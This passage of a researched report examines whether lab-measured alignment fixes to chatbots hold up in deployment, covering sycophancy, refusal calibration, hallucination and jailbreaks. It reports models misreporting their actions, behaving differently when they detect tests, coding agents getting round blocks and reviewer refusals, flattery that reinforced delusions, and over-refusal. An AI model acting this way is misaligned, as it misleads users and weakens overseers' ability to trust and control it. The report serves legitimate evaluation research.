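# How often alignment improvements measured in the lab hold up in real deployment

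## What counts as an alignment improvement, and what it means for one to hold up

An alignment improvement, or fix for short, is a change that a developer makes to an AI model, or to the safeguards around it, to bring the model's behaviour closer to what the developer intends. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such changes with most releases. They test the changed model, report that it flatters less or invents fewer facts, and then release it to users whose conversations may be very different from the test. Attrition is the loss of some or all of the measured improvement between test and deployment. Drug developers use the same word when compounds that look good in the laboratory fail later.

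### How developers change a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of it. This makes it good at continuing documents but unreliable as an assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. OpenAI first trains the model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

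A fix can take the form of a new reward signal in training. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored its replies in realistic conversations for flattery and trained the model on those scores, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's published report on the model's safety testing.

Other fixes change what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. Developers add classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, or they rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. OpenAI considers system prompts easy to modify but weaker than post-training, though they can still have a large effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the bare model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 99.53% when it was given the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site. The bare model's failure rate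 was about eleven times as high, so a test of the bare model may describe behavior that many users never encounter.

### What developers check before release

An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, outside live use, and scores the answers. In expert spot checks, which are looser, experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether its behaviour seems right. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to make the model misbehave. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new version, and the developer compares their thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of users on the old version.

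OpenAI had offline evaluations, expert review and A/B tests in place in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Only the A/B tests among these checks measure how ordinary users behave, and they cover only what the developer thought to count.

Offline evaluations are often deliberately much harder than ordinary use. For example, OpenAI publishes results on Challenging Prompts, a set of production prompts it chose because earlier models misbehaved on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. The production rate measures how often a behaviour occurs in real user traffic, usually per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports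 both figures for GPT-5.2. The model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of the Challenging Prompts about hate, but its production rate of hateful output was 17.8 per 100,000 turns, more than a hundred times lower.

Williams and colleagues tested a newer check called deployment simulation. The developer cuts off each of a set of real past conversations after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The developer doesn't pick the conversations for difficulty, so it can use the share of bad replies directly as a forecast of the rate in production.

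Real conversations also reduce evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change how the model behaves. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, users may not see part of the improvement measured on that test.

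### Four behaviours and how developers score them

Four behaviours matter to nearly everyone who uses a chatbot, and developers regularly publish scores for them.

**Sycophancy** is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts warrant. For example, a chatbot might praise a user's plan to put their savings into a café on a street with no passers-by. OpenAI measures sycophancy by scoring replies to a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out flattery. Anthropic has one model play an investigator in about 4,100 simulated sessions while another scores the transcripts on several dozen traits, including sycophancy. Anthropic cautions that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and are mainly useful for comparing models. A score that falls by half therefore does not mean that half as many users are flattered.

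**Refusal calibration** means declining harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed should get an answer, and a model that declines is over-refusing. Anthropic tests models with a set of harmful prompts and a set of benign ones, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports the share of harmful prompts that the model handled without assisting harm, and the share of benign prompts that it refused. Both figures are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful set. Where to draw the line between harmful and harmless answers is partly a matter of policy. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flagged many such answers for their procedural detail,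 even where they discouraged drug use.

**Hallucination** is a false or invented statement presented as fact, as when a student asks for sources on a minor battle and gets the title of a book that doesn't exist. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a model with web access check the factual claims in each answer. The standard GPT-5 model's share of claims with errors was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and its share of answers with a major error was 44% lower. The size of the improvement depends on whether one counts claims or answers, so a comparison between a test and production has to use the same unit in both. Anthropic reports results on a quiz that the model must answer from memory, with each answer marked correct, incorrect or an abstention. Counting abstentions matters because a model can reduce its errors by declining to answer more often.

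A **jailbreak** is an input designed to make a model produce content its safeguards should block. For example, a user who is refused a drug recipe might ask for a scene from a novel in which a chemist explains it to an apprentice. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. OpenAI runs a fixed set of attacks and also uses automated attackers that adapt over several turns. In the adaptive test, the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. Under this strict standard, a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would still fail against about 63% of attackers who try a hundred times. OpenAI runs these tests without its production classifiers, so the deployed system is harder to jailbreak than the score suggests.

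### Model graders and their errors

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so developers leave most of the scoring to a model grader, a language model that labels other models' answers according to written instructions. RAND, an American research institute, found that in several cases a simple grader matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

It is also unclear how far to trust the labels. When OpenAI compared its GPT-5 hallucination grader with human checkers, the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did. This favors the grader, but it also means that the human labels are an unreliable standard. In jailbreak research, even less checking is done. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that almost every paper in the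 field relies on an automated judge and that authors rarely check it.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer changed the safety verdicts of every grader it tested. Graders that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected by these features. This complicates before-and-after comparisons, because a fix that changes both the tone and the substance of a model's answers could change the score through tone alone.

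Even a grader with no such weakness distorts the result if it makes ordinary mistakes. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *q*₁ the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share it accepts is then

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

A grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. It also shrinks differences, so a true gain of ten percentage points is measured as six. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the two error rates on a human-labelled sample and using them to correct the reported accuracy.

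### Five outcomes and the retained share

After release, a gain can hold, meaning the bad behaviour falls about as much in production as it did on the test. It can also shrink or vanish. It can reverse, so that the behaviour improves on the test but gets worse in production. Or it can hold while another behaviour gets worse. Pre-release testing sometimes reveals such a trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered markedly less than its predecessor but gave discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies slightly more often.

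The retained share puts a number on the first four outcomes. It is the proportional fall of a bad behaviour in production divided by its proportional fall on the test:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})/P_{\text{old}}}{(T_{\text{old}} - T_{\text{new}})/T_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *P* is the production rate and *T* is the failure rate on the test. Suppose a fix cuts test failures from 20% to 10%, a fall of 50%, while the production rate falls from 40 to 30 per 100,000 turns, a fall of 25%. The retained share is 25/50, or 0.5. A value of 1 means the gain held in full, a value near 0 means it vanished, and a negative value means it reversed. The retained share does not include harm to other behaviours, each of which has to be measured separately.

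The formula uses proportional falls because test and production levels are not comparable, as the hundredfold gap for hateful output shows. It is unreliable when the test result barely changed. If test failures in the example had fallen from 20% to only 19%, the same production figures would give a retained share of 5, which would reflect the small denominator more than the fix.

Grader errors also bias the retained share downward when a behaviour is much rarer in production than on the test. Suppose a fix halves a behaviour everywhere, from 20% to 10% on the test and from 40 to 20 per 100,000 replies in production. The grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 good ones. On the test, these false alarms are negligible next to thousands of real failures, so the measured fall is still about 50%. In production, they make up a third or more of everything flagged.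 The measured rate there falls from about 56 to 38 per 100,000, or 32%, which gives a retained share of 0.64 even though the fix lost none of its effect. Some of the apparent loss in deployment may therefore come from grader errors on rare behaviours.

### Why "how often" needs a denominator

A list of documented fixes that reversed after release doesn't show how often fixes reverse unless we also know how many were shipped. Ten reversals would be half of twenty fixes, but only one in two hundred if developers had shipped two thousand. Failures are also more likely to be documented than successes, since people seldom have a reason to write about a fix that works as planned. Outsiders can't easily count the fixes either. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged in 2025 that its release notes had said too little about what it changed.

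The same problem arises when judging a single fix. A hundred screenshots of flattering replies don't show how often a deployed model flatters users unless we also know how many replies were fine, and that number is in private logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that privacy usually prevents developers from sharing real conversations with outside evaluators. Even the developer's own count may be incomplete. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement.

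Rare behaviours also require very large samples. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Measuring a change in the rate takes far more data. With 100,000 turns from each version, chance alone would produce a difference as large as a fall from 40 cases to 30 about one time in four. With a million turns from each, a fall from 400 cases to 300 would be convincing.

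Outsiders have a partial substitute in WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write fresh replies to a sample of these conversations, and the resulting estimates differed from the true production rates by a factor of about three on average. This is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to show whether a fix that halved a behaviour on the test kept all of its effect in deployment or only half.

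The available kinds of evidence differ mainly in how they cope with these gaps:

- Case reports show that a fix can fail and sometimes why, but give no rate.
- Developers' measurements before and after release can yield a retained share, for the fixes that developers choose to report.
- A forecasting study with production data covers every behaviour on a list fixed in advance, including those that did not improve.
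- Independent tests of released products come from people with no stake in the result, who cannot see the traffic.
- Live trials of jailbreak defences add attackers who adapt and ordinary users who suffer the false alarms.
- Theory gives reasons to expect shrinkage even when nobody has made a mistake, among them regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good first result to be followed by a more ordinary one.
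- Controlled experiments vary one condition at a time and so can identify what weakens a fix, though not how common that condition is in real use.
- Drug development offers a comparison from a field that has counted its failures against its attempts for decades.

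## Case reports of fixes that failed or reversed after release

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-documented failure so far. The company published an account of the training, the tests and the decision to release, and journalists later interviewed the staff involved. Records of the other cases have larger gaps, usually about what the developer tested before release.

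### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. Its engineers tried many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. According to OpenAI, these changes were supposed to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the app. The reasoning was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

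Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed how OpenAI chose the version from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on those. A version known internally as HH did best, as users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

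Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish with praise. Accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH because its metrics were good, despite the unease of some experienced testers.

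None of those numbers measured sycophancy. The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. Yet OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release like this one, and argues that having so many makes it easy to assume they cover everything that matters.

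OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI considered a safety concern. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

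In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company put the problem down to too much weight on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May added that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while a signal that favours agreeable answers gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the agreeable signal has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

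$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w,$$

which means when *w* is above about 0.29. One such signal with a weight of 0.1 leaves candour ahead. Three of them, each with a weight of 0.1, put flattery ahead, even though a separate test of each would have found nothing wrong.

Lambert's explanation is similar. Reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to raise whichever is easiest to raise, and user approval may have been too easy. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

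It is less certain that the thumbs signal was the main cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in several families of models after each stage of training. Two of its measures, validation of the user and indirectness, jumped in every family when the models were trained on example answers. Later training on preferences between answers added little or nothing. That result describes the usual course of training in other models, so a badly weighted reward could still have caused the sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and its account includes no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

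OpenAI then changed its release rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Some of these practices have become routine. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a comparison with the previous production model on Challenging Prompts and described continued monitoring after launch.

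The rollback only partly fixed the problem. It restored a version from late March with the internal name GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Comparing HH with GG would therefore understate how much more sycophantic ChatGPT had become over the spring.

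Nobody can calculate a retained share for this update because OpenAI had no sycophancy score from before the release. OpenAI also never showed an improvement in sycophancy that could later reverse, so the case is less a reversal than a gain on one measure (users liked the replies) that came with a loss on another. Lambert wonders whether the withdrawn model was the better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

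### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, to respond with empathy and to refer people to a crisis line. When classifiers detect a reply that breaks these rules, they block it. Before a release, OpenAI also checks how the model answers questions about suicide.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers sometimes let content through because they underestimated how serious it was.

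Longer conversations carry more risk partly because each reply is another chance for a safeguard to fail, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. A safeguard that worked on 99.9% of replies, each independent of the others, would still fail at least once in about 39% of conversations with 500 replies. OpenAI's admission is more serious because it means that the chance of failure on each reply can also rise as the conversation goes on.

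Some independent evidence fits this account. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT website and graded the replies. GPT-4o's suggestions to seek outside help peaked at the fourth of twenty turns, so a test that stopped there would have missed the later decline. The decline doesn't prove that the safeguard weakened, because a chatbot that has already recommended a doctor may have less reason to do so again.

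OpenAI's routine monitoring missed the problem. In early 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* report that one of the first signs came in March, when Altman and other executives received a run of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The newspaper later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

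The admission also followed a wrongful-death suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company called the death a tragedy and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. This doesn't establish that the safeguards worked, because the failure OpenAI had described in August could occur in a conversation with many correct referrals.

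These allegations remain unproven. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with about a dozen others that accuse ChatGPT of harming users' mental health, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In October, Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the lawyers behind four new private suits expected those suits to join the proceeding. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases also allege that OpenAI did too little safety testing, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the cases go to trial, they may reveal test results that outsiders have never seen.

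In its August post OpenAI said it was strengthening safeguards for long conversations, working on making them persist across chats, and adjusting the classifiers' thresholds. It also promised parental controls. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October that aimed to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress. That month Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better and gave more specific advice, but still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made meaningful improvements there. On this evidence GPT-5 was better overall but still weak in long conversations, where GPT-4o had failed.

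### GPT-5 and the return of warmth

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, and its own tests before the August 2025 release showed less flattery. Many users disliked the result. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a forum full of complaints and a post with 10,000 upvotes from someone who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. Some of the anger had causes other than the loss of warmth. OpenAI had removed the older models without notice, which disrupted some people's work routines, and others suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models.

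On 15 August, according to Dataconomy, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had described the original version as "just very to the point". OpenAI said users would now see small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the earlier GPT-5 personality, but it gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's input differs from sycophancy.

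OpenAI's claim could be true or false depending on how graders are told to define sycophancy. Kirgis and colleagues told their graders to count "overt praise" as sycophancy, so "Great start" might well have counted against the model in their study. A grader told to flag only undeserved praise could accept the same phrase.

Outsiders tested GPT-5, but they mostly compared it with GPT-4o. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 came first, with 87 points, on Spiral-Bench, an automated test by the independent researcher Sam Paech of how models respond to delusional thinking. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the ChatGPT website and found about three times as much bad behaviour per turn in GPT-4o as in GPT-5. Their measure combines sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, and weights each instance by its strength. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed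 back against the user. Neither study compares GPT-5 just before and just after the warmth update, so neither can confirm or refute the claim that sycophancy did not rise. The nearest thing to such a comparison is an anecdote in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, where a programmer complained that "Great question!" had started to appear in responses, then allowed that it might be a one-off.

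The study by Kirgis and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how much an improvement can shrink between a standard test setting and the product. Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to the model, while most people use the website or app. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Bad behaviour therefore fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by about two-thirds on the website and by at least roughly five-sixths through the API. If the API represents the lab test and the website represents deployment, at most about 80% of the improvement held up. This figure is very approximate because the user was simulated, each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders' scores for individual turns correlated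 at just 0.41.

Some of the users who found GPT-5 cold may have noticed a real fault. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models on conversations where flattery would be wrong and on others where the user deserved some validation. With an ordinary system prompt, seven of the eight withheld deserved validation in at most 5.5% of cases. A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made them withhold deserved validation much more often. The rate rose from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. A version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased the rate in two of the four models tested with it. Both prompts would look like improvements on a test that measured only sycophancy.

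Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, a result that *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites. This doesn't show that OpenAI's small change to add warmth back had that effect, but it is a reason to want the figures.

In October, according to four employees, OpenAI's Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again, and customers gained a choice of personalities. Even when a fix works and the tests behind it are sound, a developer can partly reverse it because users dislike it.

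### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

Google adjusted the image generator in its Gemini chatbot to counter bias in how it depicted people, but overcorrected. Lambert describes the result as forced diversity in answers to historical queries, where it was factually wrong. Public backlash exposed the problem, and in February 2024 Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people.

More varied pictures are arguably a better answer to a request for a picture of a doctor, which leaves the person's appearance open, but a request for a particular historical group limits how the people should look. Google's correction would have passed a test made up entirely of requests like the one for a doctor, and it would have scored higher the more strongly Google applied it.

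Lambert thinks the public would have forgiven the error more easily if Google had published a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, the written rules for its models, with a commitment to historical accuracy. Outsiders could then have seen that the images broke Google's own rules, instead of having to guess whether the company wanted this behaviour. Similarly, Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, though Lambert blames errors in training and evaluation.

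### A model that changed under the same name

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested one API endpoint (the fixed address under which a developer offers a model) twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. They noticed only because they had repeated their own test. This case is harder to classify because a company can replace the model behind a name or rewrite its instructions at any time, and outsiders cannot tell which happened or whether the change was meant to fix something else.

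An independent audit can only show that an improvement has held up in the version tested, and users may be talking to a different version by the time the audit appears. OpenAI describes the endpoints in this study in its documentation as a way to evaluate the models on the ChatGPT website. But GPT-4o on the website referred users to outside help 40 times as often as GPT-4o through the API, so the endpoints were a poor guide to the product even on a single date.

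### How publicity selects the cases

These cases became public because of who noticed them and how quickly, so a rare and unremarkable fault might never come to light. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and it came to light within two days. The weakness in long conversations affected far fewer people, many of whom were in no position to recognise it. OpenAI acknowledged that weakness more than two years after the company began training its models on how to respond to self-harm.

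Milder failures also get less attention. Lambert mentions that many programmers considered Claude 3.7 worse than its predecessor because it hallucinated and behaved oddly, and that OpenAI's o3 had strange new hallucinations as well as new abilities. Neither led to a rollback like GPT-4o's. Lambert writes that weird models are common in AI development and is in some ways impressed that such episodes don't happen more often.

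Some of the reporting includes figures, but they don't establish how often ChatGPT fails. According to Platformer, the *Wall Street Journal* analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or false claims to users who seemed to believe them. That is well under 1%, but people may post their strangest conversations or keep the most distressing ones private, so the true rate could be lower or higher. OpenAI estimated from a statistical sample that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate doesn't depend on which conversations people post, but it measures the users' condition rather than how often ChatGPT answered them badly.

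Of these case reports, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback comes closest to providing a failure rate, because it includes the total number of updates. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. If that count includes the April update, OpenAI withdrew one of the five, and Altman's remark about the last couple of updates suggests that two had a serious sycophancy problem. But each update combined many separate changes, some of which probably worked as planned. The count also covers only one model from one company, and it is public only because an update went wrong.

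## Developers' own measurements before and after release

Calculating how much of a lab improvement is retained in deployment requires measuring the same change twice, once on a test and once in real or representative traffic. OpenAI has published both measurements for several changes since August 2025, covering flattery, deception, invented facts, cyber misuse, the conduct of coding agents and conversations with users in distress. OpenAI chose the test, the traffic and the grader in every case.

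### Flattery in GPT-5

On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Dividing these reductions by the offline reduction gives retained shares of 1.08 and 1.17.

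As far as anyone can tell, the gain held in full. The small excess over 1 means little, because OpenAI gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The two figures also have different units, since the test result is a score on a scale OpenAI doesn't explain and the live result is a share of replies.

OpenAI's training against flattery used realistic conversations, similar to those GPT-5 would later have, which may help explain the good result. But it is unclear whether the grader that scored the training replies also scored the test and the live sample. If it did, a model that had learned to score well with the grader without flattering less would have done well on all three.

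The live figure soon went out of date, because OpenAI made the model warmer eight days after its release and published no new measurement.

### Deception and invented facts

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming that the model ran a program when it didn't. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, sometimes gave such replies. To reduce them in o3's successor, GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish.

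Three of the tests closely resemble that training. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, the deception rate fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, from 61% to 11% on tasks with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about images that OpenAI had removed. These are relative reductions of 64%, 82% and 90%.

To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI ran a monitor over the written reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of production. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, a fall of 56%. The retained share is therefore 0.88, 0.69 or 0.63, depending on the test. OpenAI used a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking, so the figure is a pre-release estimate.

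Part of the shrinkage may come from the monitor's errors. On an internal dataset, 81% of its flags were correct (its precision) and it caught 84% of deceptive replies (its recall). If the same precision applied to o3's traffic, false alarms would make up about 0.9 of the 4.8 percentage points. If false alarms were equally common among GPT-5 Thinking's replies, real deception would have fallen from about 3.9% to 1.2% of replies, or by 69%, and the three retained shares would rise to between 0.77 and 1.09.

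The choice of test matters even more. OpenAI ran a fourth test, AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of them and o3 declined 44%, so failures fell by only 16%. Measured against this test, the same traffic figure gives a retained share of 3.5.

Hallucination results vary in the same way. GPT-5 Thinking's share of false claims was 65% lower than o3's on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic. It was more than 80% lower on public question sets that call for long answers, which puts the retained share at 0.81 or less. On a quiz of short factual questions, without web access, the hallucination rate fell only from 46% to 40%, a 13% reduction, which would put the retained share at 5. Someone who chooses the lab test after seeing the results can therefore make the same improvement appear to shrink or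 grow in deployment.

The improvement in deception did not last through the next release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking was deceptive in 7.7% of its replies and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 1.6%, which it describes as slightly lower than GPT-5's rate. Both figures come from large samples of A/B traffic from before GPT-5.2's release. GPT-5.1 had therefore lost most or all of the earlier gain, and its rate was higher than o3's 4.8%, although the monitor may have changed in between. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, published a month earlier, included no deception figures.

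The standard tests would have given a mixed warning. GPT-5.1 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5 Thinking on impossible coding tasks and broken browsing tools. It did clearly worse only on the missing-image test, where the failure rate rose from 9% to about 34%.

With GPT-5.2, deception fell by 79% in real traffic but rose on two of the tests. On coding tasks, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. When an image was missing and the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, it rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI says the model prioritized the formatting instruction over admitting that it had no image. In some of the coding failures, GPT-5.2 had tried to write a missing codebase from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign. As in real traffic, the rate fell on a test using prompts that resembled traffic that had previously led ChatGPT to deceive, from 11.8% to 5.4%, or by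 54%.

OpenAI also measured how often replies broke its cybersecurity rules. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the violation rate fell from 7.0% to 0.7% on synthetic prompts and from 13.4% to 3.4% on production traffic. These are relative reductions of 90% and about 75%, so the retained share is 0.83.

A rougher comparison is possible for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and looked for misbehaviour such as using privileged access without clear approval. Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags. The falls on artificial tests were larger:

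- When an error message or policy blocked the way, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, a fall of 70%.
- When an automatic reviewer had refused a command, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did.
- In simulated office work, with the rules on asking permission that users get by default, unintended outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, or by 63%.

The retained shares in these results range from 0.53 to 0.85. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model cannot have been trained on them. The simulation covers OpenAI employees, whose requests may differ from those of the public.

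### The October 2025 update for users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped the company improve how its default model handles three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about self-harm or suicide, and those in which a user relies on the chatbot at the expense of real relationships. OpenAI measured the resulting update of 3 October 2025 in three ways.

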